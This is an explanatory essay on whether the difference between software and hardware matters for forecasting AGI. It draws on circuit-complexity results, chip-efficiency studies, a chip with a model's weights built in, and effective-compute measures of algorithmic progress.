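# Whether the software-versus-hardware distinction matters for progress toward artificial general intelligence

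## What is the claim that software is virtual circuitry?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive usually attribute AI progress to better hardware and better software. Hardware is the physical machinery of computing: chips, memory and the links between them. Software is the instructions and data that people can change without rebuilding the machine.

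Engineers can in principle turn any program into a circuit, and a general-purpose chip running that program imitates the circuit. Some people have concluded from this that software is a kind of virtual circuitry, and that it therefore makes no difference whether AI advances through better programs or better chips.

An algorithm is the procedure a program follows to solve a problem, such as sorting a list of names by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order until no such pair remains. In AI, the word mainly refers to a model's design and training method. During training, a computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its outputs fit a set of examples or score well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point, so multiplying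 1.5 by 2.25 and then adding 0.5 takes two. Researchers count the operations needed to run the finished model separately, as inference compute.

Weights count as software, since a developer can copy or replace them without changing the chips. But they come from long training runs on many chips, not from programmers, so much of the software in modern AI is itself a product of hardware. Algorithms are different because somebody has to think of them.

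Computer graphics are a familiar example of a function that moved from software into a chip. To draw a scene in a video game, a computer has to calculate the colour of every dot on the screen. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 dots that redraws 60 times a second needs about 124 million colours a second. A general processor can run a program that calculates them, but slowly. A graphics processor uses circuits designed for the purpose, which handle many dots at once. The blogger Gene Callahan gave this example in *Hardware Is Like the Brain, and Software Is Like Our Thoughts, Right?* (2012), along with floating-point processors, which took over decimal arithmetic from slower programs. Callahan added that a company could build Microsoft Word as a machine. It would be a bad investment, because the first copy would cost more to make and every bug fix would mean swapping components instead of posting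 a new version online.

Designers sometimes put functions in hardware even though software is easier to change. Callahan points out in *Thoughts on software and hardware* (2014) that the original Macintosh needed very little working memory because Apple had put much of the operating system into the hardware. That part of the operating system still consisted of instructions, but Apple could not revise them without replacing a chip.

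### The 2011 exchange

A short version of the claim came out of an online debate about AI in early 2011, which started as an argument about chip design. One participant estimated that general-purpose processors were inefficient by a factor of around 10,000 at the kind of computation AGI would need, so redesigning the chips could by itself bring a decade's worth of exponential improvement. The remedy would be a special-purpose chip (an ASIC), which is designed for one kind of computation and can leave out much of what a general processor needs for other work.

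A critic asked how anyone could arrive at such a number when so little was known about an AGI's algorithms. The proponent answered that the choice of algorithm mattered little, because all the main candidates spent most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers, and simple operations repeated on that scale suit dedicated circuits.

The critic then objected that fixing an algorithm in a chip stops anyone from improving it directly. The critic thought this mattered especially for AGI, because a system that learns as flexibly as a human brain might need to change its own algorithms a great deal. The proponent replied that a circuit can contain a learning procedure. On this view, the brain's cortex runs a single unchanging algorithm that adjusts the strength of connections, and a chip with the same algorithm built in would keep learning without any change to its design. The critic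 answered that such a chip could still change only within limits, and that more flexible algorithms gain less from hard-wiring.

The proponent made the general claim in reply to this, after asking what the limits were being compared with. Any circuit amounts to some program. The circuit of a general processor amounts to a program for simulating other circuits, and the program in the computer's memory determines which circuit it simulates.

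A processor can simulate a circuit one logic gate at a time. To simulate a gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, it reads two stored bits, combines them, and writes the result to a third place in memory, which represents the gate's output wire. If the processor repeats this for every gate in the right order, it produces the same output as the whole circuit. The circuit is "virtual" in that its wires are places in memory and the same physical parts compute each gate in turn. A program can also be translated into a circuit, though each form has its drawbacks.

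The critic's last point was that if AI goes through many generations of rapidly improving algorithms, the work takes much less time and effort when each generation does not require new hardware. The proponent accepted this trade-off and said that the existing mix of general processors and special-purpose chips reflected it, but expected the balance to shift toward specialised chips. A slowdown in the shrinking of circuits would favour them, and the proponent expected algorithms for most complex problems to run out of large improvements sooner than hardware, even if algorithmic gains dominated at first. The proponent guessed that AGI would run on a mixture of processors, most of them wide arrays of specialised arithmetic circuits, with the layout of the network still reprogrammable.

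The equivalence between software and hardware is not enough to show that the distinction doesn't matter for AGI. The person who defended the equivalence still distinguished hardware from algorithms when making a forecast, which depended on one of them running out of room for improvement before the other. The critic could have accepted the claim about simulation and kept the objection, which was about how long a revision takes and how much it costs.

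### The textbook version

The equivalence of hardware and software is standard teaching. *Structured Computer Organization*, an undergraduate textbook by Andrew Tanenbaum and Austin (sixth edition, 2012), states that the two are logically equivalent. It describes a computer as a stack of levels, with digital circuits near the bottom, the instructions the processor accepts above them, and the languages most programmers use at the top. Translators or interpreters turn a program written at one level into something a lower level can carry out.

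The boundary between hardware and software has moved within this stack. In the first digital computers, in the 1940s, circuits carried out the machine's instructions directly. In 1951 the British computer scientist Maurice Wilkes designed a machine with an extra level called a microprogram, a small built-in program that breaks each instruction into simpler steps for the circuits. In the 1970s designers began to remove the microprogram and reduce the number of instructions. A programmer writing instructions could give the same command in either kind of machine without knowing whether a circuit or a microprogram carried it out.

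"Logically equivalent" describes what a machine can be made to do, not how quickly it does it or how much it costs to change the design. Callahan holds that there is no essential difference between software and hardware except in economics, since software is cheap to reconfigure and hardware is expensive. That exception may be a detail to someone writing a textbook on computer organisation, but it could matter a lot to someone trying to predict how fast a technology will improve.

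One of Callahan's readers asked whether software must be a pattern rather than a concrete object, since the same program can exist on different machines. Callahan replied that it counts as the same program only because of high-level languages, and that a translator still has to turn it into something specific to each machine before it can run. But Callahan agreed that the source code expresses an idea independent of any particular machine. That idea is close to what AI researchers mean by an algorithm. The comparison with circuits describes this part of software least well, because an algorithm remains the same discovery when it is run on new chips or built directly into silicon.

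### Lanier and Kurzweil on the pace of software

A decade before the 2011 debate, two well-known technologists had started from the opposite assumption, that hardware and software were different things, and argued about how far software lagged behind. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier criticised what he saw as a faith that faster chips would lead to human-level machines.

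Lanier accepted that chips were improving. He took Moore's Law to mean that computation got roughly twice as fast for a given cost every year and a half. On that trend, a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, after about twenty doublings. In his Edge essay, he called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that people did not seem to write software much better as computers got much faster.

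Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Ten years earlier the indexing had taken about an hour. By 2000, on a laptop far faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. Lanier gave several reasons. For many algorithms, the work grows faster than the amount of data. If a program has to compare every item with every other, a hundred times as many items means about 10,000 times as many comparisons, so a processor a hundred times faster still needs a hundred times as long. The capacity of his hard disks had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to them, which created a bottleneck. And large programs accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly. Lanier called the underlying problem "brittleness", meaning that software breaks before it bends.

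Lanier's laptop is better evidence about complete computer systems than about algorithms. It was slow partly because of the disk connection, which is hardware, and partly because he had more files. He conceded that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but his conclusion did not depend on software having stopped improving. He saw no evidence that Moore's Law was steep enough to overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also doubted that someone could write a neural network and have it reach a moment of insight once chips were fast enough.

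The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's targets, answered in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He agreed that software improved more slowly than hardware but denied that it had stalled. He estimated that software development productivity doubled about every six years, while processor price-performance, the computation a given sum of money buys, doubled about every year. At those rates, software productivity would grow fourfold over twelve years and processor price-performance about 4,000-fold.

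Kurzweil based the six-year doubling time on his own experience. He wrote that teams of three or four people could now achieve in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Doubling every six years for 25 years multiplies productivity by about 18, which is roughly consistent with his account. But this figure measures how much useful software a programmer produces, and a team could become ten times more productive without discovering a better algorithm. One person could also discover a much better algorithm while programmers in general remained no more productive.

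His other example is speech-recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a package with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training. At the time of his reply, $50 bought a far more accurate package with 100,000 words that needed only five minutes of training. A dollar therefore bought 10,000 times as much vocabulary. Kurzweil presented this as progress in the price-performance of software, but the later package also ran on much faster computers, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement would have been possible on the old ones. Separating the contributions of software and hardware requires running old and new algorithms on comparable hardware, or working out how much computation each needs to reach the same result.

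The two men disagreed less about what human-level AI would require than the tone of their dispute suggests. Kurzweil said that adequate hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and looked to the study of the brain for the missing methods. He also thought that neural networks and other self-organising methods could produce complex behaviour without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic. Both men were writing about the software of around 2000, most of which people had written line by line. Their estimates record expert opinion at that time and do not measure progress in the kind of AI that came later.

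### The argument in steps

The case for ignoring the distinction is easier to examine when each step stands on its own. A careful version runs like this:

1. For any program there is a circuit that computes the same function, and for any circuit there is a program that does. "Function" here has its mathematical sense, a rule that assigns an output to each input.
2. What an AI system can do depends only on the function it computes.
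3. A gain from better software and a gain from better hardware are therefore the same kind of gain.
4. Forecasts of AGI therefore do not need to treat the two separately.

The textbook equivalence supports the first step. The second step is an additional assumption, and whether it is true depends on what "can do" means. Two systems that give the same answer to every question have the same abilities in one sense, but if one takes a second and the other takes a century, only the faster one is useful to someone waiting for the answer. The step to "the same kind of gain" also shifts the comparison from finished systems to the changes that produce them. Two finished systems may be equivalent even though one came from a new idea about training and the other from a new chip factory.

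People who say that software and hardware are "the same" can mean at least three things. The most modest is that software and hardware can implement the same function. Someone can accept this claim about what is possible and still believe that chips improve much faster than programs, as Kurzweil did, or that redesigning a chip is a slow way to try out an idea, as the critic in 2011 did.

A stronger meaning is that gains in software and gains in hardware can be measured in the same unit. If a new algorithm reaches the old result with half the operations, it seems natural to count it as a doubling of hardware, and researchers have built a measure called effective compute on that idea. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on whether a self-improving AI would improve explosively, uses a simple model with the same structure. It takes an AGI's intelligence to be on the order of *u* × *h*, where *u*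 is the quality of its software and *h* the capability of its hardware. Doubling either one doubles the product, so in this model a doubling of software quality always has the same effect as a doubling of hardware capability. Whether real algorithms behave this way has to be measured, because a new algorithm might be equivalent to a doubling of hardware on a small computer and to much more, or much less, on a large one.

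In its strongest form, the claim means that it makes no practical difference whether software or hardware improves. Being able to measure both kinds of improvement in a common unit would not be enough to establish this. Suppose a programmer makes a video game run twice as fast, and a chip company releases a graphics processor that is also twice as fast. A player sees the same improvement from either. But everyone who owns the game can download the software improvement that evening, while the hardware improvement reaches only people who buy the new processor, and only as fast as the factory can make them. Someone who holds that the distinction does not matter for AGI has to argue either that such differences are small for AI or that they do not affect the forecast or decision in question.

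## Can any program be built as a circuit, and what does each form cost?

The argument's first step, that every program has a matching circuit, has a mathematical proof. The proof also gives the circuit's size, so it is a good starting point for estimating the resources each form needs.

### From program to circuit

The proof uses a simple model of a computer, the Turing machine. It has a tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. For example, if the machine is in state A and the cell under the head holds a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move the head one cell to the right and switch to state B. Each step applies one rule. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can, though usually more slowly.

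A Turing machine with fixed rules does a single job, like a special-purpose chip. But its rules are a finite text, so somebody can write them on another machine's tape, next to the input. A universal machine reads that text as data and does whatever the first machine would do. *Turing Machines and Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives a limit on the resulting slowdown. If the original machine takes *T* steps, the universal one needs at most about *C* × *T* × log *T* steps, where *C* depends on the program but not on the input. A general-purpose processor is a practical counterpart of the universal machine.

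In the opposite direction, a program can be turned into a circuit once the input length and the number of steps *T* are fixed. "Circuit" here means a network of gates without loops, so each gate works once. The circuit is laid out as a grid, with a row for every step and a column for every tape cell the head could reach. A cell's contents after a step depend only on what that cell and its two neighbours held before the step, whether the head was at any of them, and what state it was in. A small circuit of fixed size can compute this, so a copy of it is placed at every point of the grid and connected to the row before. The last row holds the answer. The number of gates is proportional to *T*², as University of Washington course notes explain.

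Most of these gates are wasted, because only the cell under the head can change in each step. The grid includes them all because the head's path depends on the input, which the builder doesn't know. *Relations Among Complexity Measures* (Pippenger and Fischer, 1979) shows how to avoid most of this waste by first converting the program to run on an "oblivious" machine, whose head follows the same path whatever the input is. The builder then knows in advance which cell each step can change, and needs only one small circuit per step.

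The conversion costs a factor of about log *T*. Instead of sending the head far out along the tape, the oblivious machine keeps its work near the middle and shifts the tape's contents back and forth, short stretches often and long stretches rarely. Let *S*(*j*) be the time it takes to simulate 2^*j* steps. The machine does the first half, then the second half, and also spends time proportional to 2^*j* on shifting:

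*S*(*j*) = 2*S*(*j* − 1) + *k* × 2^*j*

Here *k* is a constant. Every halving adds another *k* × 2^*j*, and after *j* halvings only single steps remain, so the total is roughly *k* × *j* × 2^*j*. Since *T* is 2^*j*, *j* is the base-2 logarithm of *T*, and the total is proportional to *T* log *T*. Pippenger and Fischer use the same plan for their circuit, and its size is also proportional to *T* log *T*. For a program of a million steps, *T*² is a trillion and *T* log *T* is about 20 million, before multiplying by the constants.

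The circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates that must work one after another, is proportional to *T*. Translating a step-by-step program into gates therefore does not make it parallel. Doing the same task in parallel usually requires a different procedure.

### What the theorem leaves out

The same program can sort ten names or ten million, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so one built for 1,000 names can't take another. Arora and Barak (2006), in the draft textbook chapter *Circuits*, therefore match a program with a family of circuits, one for each input length. They add that this limit may not matter much in a finite world, since an engineer can choose a maximum input size and build a circuit for it.

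A circuit family also needs a rule that generates its circuits. If people could choose each circuit separately, some families would solve problems that no program can. In Arora and Barak's example, the circuit for length *n* contains one built-in bit, which records whether program number *n* in a numbered list outputs 1 on a certain input. Each circuit is tiny, but no program can compute all the bits, so nobody could construct the family. Arora and Barak exclude such families by requiring a single program that can print the wiring of every circuit using very little memory. Under this requirement, circuit families of moderate size solve exactly the problems that moderately fast programs solve.

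The theorem also applies only when the number of steps is limited, and a program that waits for the next message has no such limit. Real chips can run such a program because they reuse the same gates on every tick of a clock. Wires lead from the outputs of gates back toward the inputs, and memory cells hold values between ticks. Arora and Barak note that a chip of size *C* that finishes in time *T* corresponds to a loop-free circuit of size about *C* × *T*. A chip with a billion gates that runs for one second at three billion ticks a second therefore corresponds to a circuit of around 3 × 10^18 gates. This "virtual circuit" is billions of times larger than the chip, too large for anyone to build.

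### Adding two small numbers

Addition is simple enough to show the different forms side by side. A two-bit number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, written in binary as 00, 01, 10 or 11.

A program can add two binary numbers the way children add on paper. It starts at the right, adds the two digits and any carry, writes the last digit of the result and moves left with the new carry. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, it first adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again writes 0 and carries 1. It writes the final carry in front, which gives 100, or 4.

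A lookup table skips the arithmetic. There are 16 possible pairs of inputs, and the table stores a three-digit answer for each.

A circuit can do the sum with seven gates. Two gates add the right-hand digits. An exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, produces the digit of the answer, and an AND gate produces the carry. The left-hand digits need five gates because the circuit must also add the carry.

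| Form | Two-bit numbers | 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Program loop | 2 rounds | 32 rounds |
| Lookup table | 48 stored bits | about 6 × 10^20 stored bits |
| Gates | 7 | 157 |

The table, the circuit and the loop all give the same answers. But the table for 32-bit numbers would fill about 76 million one-terabyte drives, while the circuit is still small. The loop handles longer numbers by running the same instructions for more rounds.

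The circuit above works out the carries one at a time, from right to left, so doubling the number of digits doubles the time. Arora and Barak describe another arrangement of gates, called carry lookahead, which works out the carries in parallel, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. Carry lookahead is a better algorithm, and chip designers can build it into an adder, so an improvement in algorithms is not always an improvement in software.

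Addition is also unusual in having such a small circuit. Arora and Barak compare the number of possible circuits of a given size with the number of possible functions. They find that almost every yes-or-no function of *n* input bits needs at least 2^*n*/(10*n*) gates when *n* is 100 or more. At 100 bits, that is about 10^27 gates. In principle, a lookup table exists for any task with inputs of limited length, including holding a conversation, but it is useless without a far more compact way of producing the same answers.

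### One layer of a neural network

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products. It does this once for each output, using different weights, and often then applies a simple rule such as replacing negative results with zero. For example, if an output has two inputs, *x* and *y*, with weights of 5 and 2, the layer computes 5*x* + 2*y*.

If the weights are in memory, the processor fetches the 5 and sends it with *x* to a multiplier, a circuit that can multiply any two numbers. It does the same with 2 and *y*, then adds the results. A chip with these weights wired in needs no multiplier. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, which a designer can do by connecting the wires differently. Five times *x* is four times *x* plus *x*, so computing it takes a shift of two places and one addition.

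Arora and Barak call this "hardwiring" an input, and note that it never has to make a circuit larger. An AND gate with one input fixed at 1 passes on the other signal, so a wire can replace it. If the fixed input is 0, the output is always 0 and the designer can remove the gate.

The two versions compute the same function, but changing the 5 to a 6 takes a single write if the weights are in memory and a new chip if they are wired in. The wired version also needs separate circuitry for every weight, and a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights. A programmable chip can reuse the same few thousand multipliers for all of them.

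But a programmable chip has to keep reading the weights from memory. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the chip has to read all of them to produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user. Nvidia's H200, a graphics processor for data centres, reads about 4.8 terabytes a second from its main memory, so it could produce at most 300 tokens a second for that user even if the arithmetic took no time.

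### How large the gaps are

An FPGA is a chip that lies between a processor and a fixed circuit. It is a grid of small logic blocks whose functions and connections the owner can change after manufacture. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose, 2007) compares a set of test designs implemented both on an FPGA and as fixed circuits, using the same generation of manufacturing technology. For designs made only of basic logic, the FPGA took up about 35 times as much silicon on average, was three to four times slower, and used about 14 times as much power for switching its gates. The gap in area fell to as little as 18 times when designs could use multipliers and memories built into the FPGA as fixed blocks.

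The energy gap can be larger for a processor that follows instructions. In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Rehan Hameed, Wajahat Qadeer and colleagues (2010) modified, in stages, a chip with four general processors encoding high-definition video. A dedicated video circuit used about 500 times less energy than the original chip. Changes that would help many kinds of program, such as instructions that work on several numbers at once, cut the chip's energy use by a factor of seven. Over 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead, such as fetching instructions and moving data, rather than arithmetic. Adding units designed for particular parts of the video procedure cut energy use by another factor of about 25, to within a factor of three of the dedicated circuit's.

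The participant in the 2011 debate who said general processors were inefficient by a factor of 10,000 was guessing about AI, and the experiment measured video encoding, which is a different task. But its gap of 500 makes a large factor believable. The experiment also supports the critic, because most of the saving came only once the designers knew which algorithm the chip would run, and changing the algorithm later could lose much of it. AI developers have also already gained part of the saving by using graphics processors instead of general processors for the heavy arithmetic.

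Software can waste a similar amount. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine's instructions, made it 47 times faster, and using all the cores made it 366 times faster than the Python version. Rearranging the work to suit the computer's fast local memory, and using instructions that handle several numbers at once, cut the time to 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the Python version.

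Every version ran on the same machine and did the same basic arithmetic, roughly 137 billion multiplications and additions, so counting only FLOP would show no progress. The gain came from rewriting the software, but a good part of it depended on cores and circuits already in the machine that the first program didn't use. AI developers already use carefully tuned code for multiplying tables of numbers, so they can't expect another factor of 60,000 from this source.

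### A chip for a single model

In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas announced a chip with a language model's weights built in. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times faster than the best alternative. Bajic also says the chip costs 20 times less to build and uses 10 times less power.

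AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the chip stores the weights in permanent memory, where a single transistor can hold four bits and do the multiplication that uses them. Ordinary memory beside it holds the working data for each conversation. Each card draws about 200 watts, and ten fit in an air-cooled server. The article puts the chip's speed at 17,000 tokens a second, compared with about 1,900 for Cerebras, which makes giant chips with a lot of fast memory. It also says the chip is 74 times as fast as the H200.

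That last figure implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200, not far below the limit of 300 that its memory would set at 16 bits per weight. So most of the speedup probably comes from not having to fetch the weights. The gap in total output is smaller than the factor of 74 in speed for one user, because a graphics processor can read a weight once and apply it to many users' requests at the same time.

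The Taalas chip also only approximates the model. To fit the weights on the chip, the company reduced them to a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that the answers are somewhat worse than those from a graphics processor. A circuit that computes exactly the same function exists in theory, but Taalas gave up some accuracy for a cheaper one. It planned to use a standard 4-bit format in its next generation.

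According to Bajic, Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, suspects a long lead time because the model in the company's first chip dated from July 2024 and was about 19 months old at the launch. Bajic says that Taalas chose the model because it was small and freely available, so its age may partly reflect how long a new company needs to develop its first product. Even two months is much longer than it takes to load new weights onto a programmable chip.

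Taalas can switch to another model by changing only two of a chip's metal layers, but only before the chip leaves the factory, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. In the article, analyst Manoj Chandra Jha recommends treating chip and model as one asset with a shorter life, because the hardware becomes obsolete when the model does. Another analyst, Charlie Dai, thinks the technology suits steady, large-scale work such as fraud detection.

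Owners can make some changes to the model through low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights in ordinary memory that adjust the results of the fixed ones. This is close to the arrangement the two sides discussed in 2011, a chip that can learn within limits. The chip can only run a finished model, because training would have to change the permanently fixed weights.

Makers of programmable chips still see a use for the approach. AMD, which sells graphics processors for AI, announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own processors (AMD, 2026). DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that the purchase is complete.

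### When cost decides what a system can do

AIXI is a good test of whether speed and energy are practical matters, separate from how intelligent a system is. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as an ideal agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No program or circuit can implement AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish.

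Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI(tl), which considers only programs up to *l* bits long and stops each after *t* steps. It is computable, so a circuit for it exists in principle, but the computation for each decision grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 200, enough bits for 25 characters of text, there are more than 10^60 programs to try.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik uses AIXI(tl) as an example of a theoretically optimal intelligence that most AI researchers think is useless for building AGI because it requires too much computation. The essay quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who concludes that coping with limited time and memory is "actually critical to intelligence", and that AGI would be trivial without those limits.

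Goertzel's point is hard to avoid if "intelligence" means anything a system could use in the world. Accepting it doesn't settle whether the software-hardware distinction matters, since efficiency can come from a faster chip or a better program. For AIXI(tl) the distinction does matter, because faster chips would never make it practical and only a different algorithm could help. Doubling the available computing power lets it search programs one bit longer, and a millionfold increase adds about 20 bits, or two and a half characters. The balance may be quite different for practical AI methods, which don't search through every possible program.

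### Where philosophers draw the line

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that the division between software and hardware is one of the myths of computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* summarises his argument as saying that the division matters in practice but does not separate two basic kinds of thing. According to an older version of the entry, one of his reasons was that people usually take software to be abstract and hardware to be physical, yet programs were once sequences of physical lever pulls. The entry also mentions Peter Suber, who went further and called hardware a special case of software.

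Timothy Colburn distinguishes software from hardware, calling software a "concrete abstraction". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that a program always exists in some physical medium, but programmers write it without thinking about a particular machine.

The Taalas chip fits Moor's position well. Llama's weights are software to Meta, which can revise them, and hardware to a company that has bought the card. But Moor's argument is about what software and hardware are, not whether the distinction matters to a forecast.

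In *Technologies and Terminology*, an essay written with help from the AI researcher Abram Demski, David Manheim imagines a hardware enthusiast who insists that software is only hardware doing something. The enthusiast would be right, but would not have predicted that programming would become a profession, or how much more complicated machines' tasks would become. Manheim gives the example of video games. Pong, an early one, was a circuit with no program, but games soon moved to software, where their makers thought in terms of variables and procedures instead of components.

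This judgement is made in hindsight, but an enthusiast who had considered the cost of changing a circuit might have foreseen programming. That prediction would rely on the economic difference that Callahan treated as the one exception to the equivalence. Either way, the enthusiast needs to know more than that the two forms compute the same function.

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it. The same string of bits can be different instructions on different processors. Bennett uses the term "computational dualism" for treating software as an intelligence separate from any machine, which he argues repeats the old mistake of treating the mind as separate from the body.

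The argument is a strong objection to claims that a program such as AIXI is optimal in itself. AIXI favours short programs, and a program's length depends on the language or universal machine that interprets it. The problem is smaller for everyday software. A translator can adapt a program to a new processor so that it gives the same answers, and according to the University of Washington notes, small changes to the model of computation make little difference to running times. Bennett is right that a program needs a machine, but developers can still improve the program without changing the machine.

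Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, argue that human brains and bodies are not hardware running software, because the way they process information grows out of their physics. For example, communication in the brain uses nearly 35 times as much energy as computation. The researchers imagine aliens who evolved to think and communicate with laser light. Such aliens would need much less energy to send signals over long distances, so their brains would probably be structured differently from ours.

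Their example from engineering is the silicon retina, an electronic sensor modelled on the eye. A human retina responds roughly to the logarithm of brightness. Transistors can naturally respond in the same way, so the designers got that part of the function with almost no extra work. A digital program could compute the same logarithms, but it would need a series of operations. Laydevant and colleagues warn that engineers also lose efficiency when they force a device to imitate an idealised mathematical neuron. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what a machine computes, not how naturally its materials compute it. But it does mean that, unlike with a computer, nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain and leave the rest unchanged.

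The first step of the numbered argument holds if it covers only inputs of limited length and a limited number of computing steps, or if the circuit can have memory and a clock. The second step, that a system's abilities depend only on the function it computes, holds only if "abilities" ignores time, energy and money, and AIXI(tl) shows how little the word would then mean. The theorem doesn't support the third step, that equal functions imply equal kinds of gain, because it compares only finished machines.

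## How can a better algorithm be counted as extra compute?

To compare software gains with hardware gains, AI researchers estimate how much more compute the old algorithm would have needed to match the new one. They then count the improvement as that much extra compute.

### From compute to error

The comparison needs a rule that connects compute to performance. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its error, which researchers call loss, is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula fitted to the losses of many models. A simple one is:

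*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*L* is the loss and *C* is training compute. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. *A* and *α* are constants, and *α* determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted this formula to small transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. With a floor of 1.9, they found an *α* of 0.093. At that value, ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

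Because error falls so slowly as compute grows, a small reduction in error is equivalent to a large increase in compute. Suppose a new algorithm leaves 10% less error above the floor than the old one at every level of compute. To get the same reduction with the old algorithm, a developer would need about 3.1 times as much compute. That number is the new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain, *f*. In general, the new algorithm with compute *C*/*f* matches the old one with compute *C*. If the old algorithm needs 10^24 FLOP and *f* is 4, the new one needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

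Researchers can use test results in place of loss. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which compares ways to improve a model after pretraining. They used training compute as a common unit because these improvements affect different benchmarks (standard tests), and ten percentage points on a mathematics test are hard to compare with ten on a general knowledge quiz.

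One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching it to use them took only about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results, not their own experiments. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

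### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by *f*, the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a baseline. If a training run uses 10^25 FLOP and its algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP by 2020 standards. Readers can interpret the figure only if they know the base year or base algorithm.

Effective compute is a more measurable version of the formula in *Why AI may not foom*, which treated an AI's intelligence as software quality times hardware. That essay measured software quality in years of research, so 80 years of work gave a quality of 80. Effective compute measures what the research achieved instead of how long it took. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) notes that image recognition researchers were using the concept by 2020.

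Ho and colleagues divide effective compute into effective model size and effective data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A better algorithm can get more out of each weight, each token, or both. If effective model size and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) bases its forecast of AGI on effective compute. The effective compute of the largest training run is the quality of the software, times the FLOP that a dollar buys, times the dollars spent. Doubling software quality therefore has, by definition, the same effect as doubling physical compute. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do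 a fifth of all cognitive work, measured by economic value. A hundredfold increase in physical compute combined with a hundredfold improvement in algorithms would provide that increase, and so would 10,000 times the physical compute with no new algorithms.

Davidson's model comes about as close as any forecast to treating software and hardware as interchangeable, but it still needs separate equations for how each one grows. The historical data suggested that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings in the FLOP a dollar buys, while each doubling for software research produced only about 1.25 doublings in software quality. The model multiplies software and hardware together, but its predictions for each depend on how research is divided between them.

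### Which contributes more?

Since effective compute is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(physical compute) + log(*f*)

Growth in effective compute can therefore be divided between physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. The table uses made-up but plausible growth rates. In the first column, physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Physical compute's share of that growth is log 4 divided by log 12, or 56%.

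| | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in physical compute | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 12-fold | 24-fold |
| Share due to compute | 56% | 44% |
| Share due to algorithms | 44% | 56% |

Compute grows equally fast in both columns, but it contributes more than algorithms in one and less in the other. Which contributes more depends entirely on the estimate for algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates differ by much more than a factor of two.

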